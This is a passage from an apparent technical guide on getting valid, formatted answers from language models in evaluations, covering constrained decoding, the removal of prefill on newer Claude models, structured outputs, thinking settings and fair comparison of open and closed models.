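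Reddy and colleagues also use two passes, with constrained decoding only in the second. On GSM8K, this raised the share of correct and valid answers from 15.2% to 39.0% for Llama 3.2 1B. On MATH-500, it raised the share from 47.6% to 58.6% for Qwen2.5 14B, even though 76.0% of the first drafts were correct. Across four of the models, the second pass almost never repaired a wrong answer and kept only 73% to 84% of the correct ones, so converting a finished answer into another format can itself introduce errors.

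In-Writing does the same job in one pass. When the model produces the token that marks the end of its reply, the software makes it continue with an answer in the required format. Because the reasoning is already complete, the constraint cannot change it. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen and colleagues report that this adds only 5 to 20 tokens.

They compared it with other methods on Llama 3 8B, without giving the model worked examples:

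| Method | GSM8K | Last Letter | Shuffled Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text, answer found by text search | 66.2% | 41.9% | 1.0% |
| Constrained from the start | 48.9% | 28.0% | 15.7% |
| Free text, answer extracted by Qwen3-32B | 74.7% | 70.1% | 27.0% |
| In-Writing | 77.9% | 70.3% | 39.2% |

The first, third and fourth methods use identical reasoning, so the differences between them come only from how each one gets the final answer. On Shuffled Objects, a model might end its reasoning with the name "Helga" and never give the letter of that option. The text search then fails, while In-Writing makes the model add the letter.

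In the October experiments, the prompt already asked for a JSON answer at the end of the reasoning, and the constrained outputs were 6 to 12 tokens longer on average. This suggests that the model often answered twice, once freely and once under the constraint. Some of the gains from validity constraints may therefore come from the model answering again with its first answer already in context.

A constraint can also make a model reason. Nguyen and colleagues forced replies to begin with "Let's think step by step", which works much like a prefill. This changed accuracy on GSM8K by −0.3 to +2.5 points. On AIME 2026, a set of competition maths problems, three models improved by 1.1 to 2.4 points, but Qwen3.5-4B fell from 62.2% to 55.6%.

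## What commercial interfaces allow

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can prefill its reply, block tokens, read its probabilities, or let it reason before applying a constraint. The provider of a commercial model decides which of these methods its interface accepts, and the list can change from one version to the next. For example, new versions of Anthropic's Claude models have rejected prefill since February 2026, and some of the latest also reject requests to switch off thinking. Structured output is still available and covers most needs, but its guarantee has exceptions that matter for survey scales and for questions a model may refuse.

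### The end of prefill on Claude

Anthropic used to recommend prefill. In *Prompting Claude for "JSON mode"*, Albert (2024) used a prefill to make Claude start with the JSON instead of an introduction, and warned that this left no room to reason first.

Claude models from 4.6 on return an error if a request ends with the start of the model's own reply. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* lists Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and older models as the ones that still accept such requests.

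In *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic says it removed prefill because models are now intelligent enough, and follow instructions well enough, to do most of what prefill was used for without it. This explains why developers can manage without prefill, but not why Anthropic removed it instead of leaving it as an option. The old conflict between prefill and thinking can't be the whole reason, because Haiku 5.5 rejects a prefill even with thinking turned off, according to the *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide*. Safety is a plausible motive, since attackers use prefills to get past refusals, but Anthropic doesn't mention it.

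Anthropic suggests replacements for five uses of prefill: fixing the output format, skipping an introduction, avoiding unnecessary refusals, continuing an interrupted reply, and reminding the model of earlier context. The list does not include measurement, and an evaluator who prefilled "The correct option is:" to control where the answer letter appears has no direct substitute.

### Asking first and retrying

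Anthropic suggests first asking for the output format in the prompt, especially in software that retries when a reply doesn't match. For classification, it recommends structured outputs or a tool with a fixed list of labels. To avoid introductions, it recommends telling the model to respond directly without preamble, and removing any preamble that still appears.

Retries and clean-up code are only necessary if the instruction sometimes fails. The advice therefore implies that an answer instruction is usually enough but not guaranteed to work, and it doesn't include a failure rate.

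Retrying also affects what an evaluator measures. Let $P(o)$ be the probability that one attempt returns exactly the permitted option $o$, and let $V$ be the sum of these probabilities over all options. If the evaluator keeps sampling until a reply is valid, the probability of ending up with option $o$ is

$$\frac{P(o)}{V}$$

and the average number of attempts is $1/V$. Take the earlier example in which a model had a probability of 0.03 of writing "Not at all" and 0.20 of writing "Mostly". Retrying would return "Mostly" 87% of the time, after an average of 4.3 attempts. Blocking tokens step by step returned it only 40% of the time. Retries are slower, but they preserve the model's own preference between the options.

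Retries also hide failures, because with enough of them nearly every question gets a valid answer, even those the model refused several times first. The share of valid replies on the first attempt shows how well the instruction worked.

### What structured output guarantees

In November 2025, Anthropic introduced structured outputs for two models in *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform*. It promised that the feature would not affect performance but gave no measurements. Lee and colleagues later found no average performance loss when they enforced JSON on Claude Haiku 4.5, which supports the claim for one model and one format.

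The feature works by constrained decoding, and Anthropic's *Structured outputs* documents it for all models on the company's own interface. An evaluator supplies a schema, which can include an "enum", a list of allowed values. The page also describes three situations in which the reply may not match:

- If Claude refuses for safety reasons, the refusal takes precedence over the schema.
- If the reply reaches its token limit, it may stop before the JSON is complete.
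- The capitalization of a listed value may change, typically in the first letter of a word after a space.

Differences in capitalization can cause errors with survey scales, though they should not affect single-letter answers. A model could return "Strongly Agree" for the listed value "Strongly agree", and a program that requires an exact match would record a valid answer as invalid. Anthropic recommends ignoring capitalization when comparing values.

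Refusals also need separate handling. The newest models run safety classifiers that can decline a request, even a harmless one. Developers can switch on an automatic fallback that sends some declined requests to another model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as the permitted substitutes for Fable 5.2. The fallback is useful in a product, but an evaluation that uses it could credit one model with another's answers.

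The schema also can't enforce a minimum or maximum on a number, so an evaluator who wants a rating from 0 to 100 has to list all 101 values or check the number afterwards. Most of Anthropic's software libraries move an unsupported limit into the field's description, so the model receives it as an instruction even though it looks like a constraint in the evaluator's code.

The order of the fields can also change, because required fields come before optional ones. If an evaluator lists an optional "reason" field before a required "answer" field, the model still has to give its answer first. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the same problem in the tests by Tam and colleagues. Making both fields required keeps them in the intended order.

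Anthropic warns that asking for step-by-step reasoning in the "reason" field may lead to a refusal, because the company restricts requests to reproduce a model's internal reasoning. It recommends asking for a short explanation instead. The Restricted Reasoning method from Ahnert and colleagues' survey study therefore might not work on Claude without changes.

Structured output on Claude also can't apply a constraint without an instruction, because Anthropic automatically adds a system prompt explaining the expected format whenever a developer uses the feature. Evaluators therefore can't use it to run the constraint-only experiment missing from the survey study. They can still test an instruction without a constraint by writing the format into the prompt and leaving the feature off.

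### Forced tool calls and room to reason

Anthropic also suggests using a tool for classification. A tool is a function that the model can call by writing its name and inputs in a set format. To classify a film review, the tool might have one input whose permitted values are "positive" and "negative". With many Claude models, the developer can force the model to call the tool instead of replying in ordinary text.

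On Haiku 5.5, forcing a tool call removes the thinking, so the response starts with the call. To let the model think first, Anthropic recommends letting it choose whether to call the tool and explaining in the prompt when to use it. The evaluator then can't force the call.

Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 don't accept forced tool calls. Developers can mark a tool as "strict", which guarantees that its inputs match the schema, but Anthropic notes that the model can still answer without calling the tool. A tool with a fixed list of labels therefore guarantees a valid label only when the model calls it. Schema-bound JSON is the safer of the two options Anthropic recommends.

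JSON output doesn't appear to involve the same trade-off. It constrains the text of the reply, and Anthropic's examples use it with Opus 5.5, a model whose thinking can't be switched off. This resembles the arrangement that worked best in the previous section, where the model reasons freely before the constraint applies.

### Getting an immediate answer

Some evaluators want a model's first reaction, without reasoning. This is difficult with the newest Claude models. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* states that a request to disable thinking returns an error, and the same applies to the Fable 5 models. Developers can only adjust an "effort" setting, which controls how much the model thinks.

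Even when thinking is "always on", the model responds directly to easier queries that don't require it, according to Anthropic. Fable 5.2 is an exception and thinks before almost every reply at high effort, its default. On a benchmark with easy and hard questions, Opus 5.5 might therefore answer some immediately and others after reasoning. An evaluator can count the responses that begin with a thinking block, although the text inside the block is empty by default.

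Two familiar shortcuts no longer work reliably. One is a line in the prompt such as "answer directly without deliberating". Fable 5.1 usually followed it, but in Anthropic's tests the line didn't stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above. The other is a very low token limit, which cuts the reply off after a single letter. Thinking tokens count towards the limit, so the response can now end before any visible text. If harder questions lead to longer thinking, the missing answers will mostly be to hard questions, and leaving them out would make the model look more accurate than it is.

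Sonnet 5.5 has a "between_tools" setting that turns off thinking before the reply, but only at high effort or below. The older Sonnet 5 lets developers disable thinking completely. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5* describes the model as following prompts literally, which suits tasks such as extracting structured data.

The table compares several Claude models with an open-weight model on the evaluator's own computer.

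| Model | Prefill | Thinking before the reply can be turned off | Forced tool call | Structured output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes, with thinking off | Yes (off by default) | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | No | Yes, at high effort or below | No | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | No | Yes | Yes, but without thinking | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | No | No | Yes |
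| Claude Fable 5.2 | No | No | No | Yes, with an exception for some organizations |
| Open-weight model run locally | Yes | Depends on the model | Yes, through constrained decoding | Yes, through constrained decoding |

Organizations that manage their own encryption keys can't use structured outputs with Fable 5.2 and have to validate replies in their own code.

### Probabilities and repeated sampling

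First-token scoring needs token probabilities, and Anthropic's migration guides for Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 don't describe a setting that returns them. Sonnet 5.5 also returns an error if a request sets the temperature, so an evaluator can't ask for greedy decoding. The same prompt may therefore give different answers in different runs.

Repeated sampling is a partial substitute. If an evaluator asks the same question $n$ times and an option has a true probability of $p$, the share of runs that return this option has a standard error of

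$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 100 runs and a true probability of 70%, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points. That is precise enough to identify a clear favourite but not to measure rare answers. An option with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 runs. A single pass through a local model gives the same information about a one-token answer.

Repeated sampling and first-token scoring also measure slightly different things. Repeated sampling counts complete replies, including any that follow different lines of reasoning, while first-token scoring measures token probabilities at one position in one context. The sampled replies are arguably the better measure for a study of what users will see.

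### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI also offers structured outputs. For GPT-5.5, it recommends removing schema definitions from the prompt where possible and using this feature instead, whereas Anthropic suggests asking for the structure in the prompt first. An evaluator who follows each company's advice will therefore give the models different prompts, which is reasonable when building a product but unhelpful in a controlled comparison.

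Developers can also shorten replies from OpenAI's models by setting "verbosity" to low. This setting doesn't limit replies to a list of allowed answers, so it can't replace an answer instruction or a schema. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* also notes that the model may spend time reasoning before any visible text appears.

Some commercial interfaces also don't provide token probabilities. *MORABLES* could get them for GPT-4o but not for the Claude and Gemini models it tested. GPT-6.1 Sol has no "none" setting for reasoning effort, which makes it harder to get an immediate answer.

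Whether a given model supports structured outputs can depend on the platform. For Claude on Google Cloud, Google's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* lists only Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 as supporting the feature, while Anthropic lists all models for the same service. Google disables structured outputs by default, so an organization's administrator has to allow them.

The two companies' documents also conflict on prefill. Google's page says that if the last message has the assistant role, the response continues from it, which can constrain part of the reply. Anthropic's documentation says that the three models on Google's list reject such requests. Google's explanation is probably left over from older models, but an evaluator can settle the question with a single test request before building a study on prefill.

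### Comparing open and closed models

These differences make it hard to run one protocol on every model. An evaluator might prefill Llama's response, use an instruction for Opus 5.5, and put both scores in the same table. The gap between the scores would then reflect differences in both the models and the methods.

Call the open model $a$ and the closed one $b$, and write $S$ for a score, with $P$ for the prefill and $I$ for the instruction. The reported gap is then

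$$S_a^P - S_b^I = (S_a^P - S_a^I) + (S_a^I - S_b^I)$$

The first bracket is the effect on the open model of changing the method. The second compares the two models under the same method, which is the comparison readers usually want. An evaluator can measure both by running the open model twice, once with each method.

In Cappelletti and colleagues' experiment, the prefill beat the instruction by an average of about 3 to 8 points, depending on the model. If a table reports open models with a prefill and closed models with only an instruction, a closed model that trails an open one by five points might be just as good. The experiment used first-token scoring in both conditions, so the gap could differ when a parser reads complete replies.

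Enforced formats raise a similar problem. Lee and colleagues could enforce only JSON on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, but they also enforced XML on GPT-5.4 nano, which made its maths accuracy collapse. Ranking the models by their average over enforced formats would penalise GPT-5.4 nano for a format that could not be enforced on the other two. Comparing the models on JSON alone avoids this.

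Comparisons over time face the same difficulty, even within one company's models. If a researcher tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a prefill and now tests Sonnet 5.5 with an instruction, the method and the model change together. Haiku 4.5 accepts a prefill, an instruction, a forced tool call and structured output, so running all four on it would show how much the method matters for at least one Claude model. But Anthropic already classes Haiku 4.5 as a legacy model, so this option may not last.

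For a new study, it is simplest to use a method that every model accepts. An answer instruction with a common parser works everywhere, and JSON with a fixed list of values works on many commercial models and, through software such as vLLM, on open-weight models. Prefill and first-token scoring can be additional tests on the open models. The evaluator also has to keep the conditions for reasoning the same across models, because a local model that answers immediately and an Opus 5.5 that thinks first are doing different tasks even with identical prompts.
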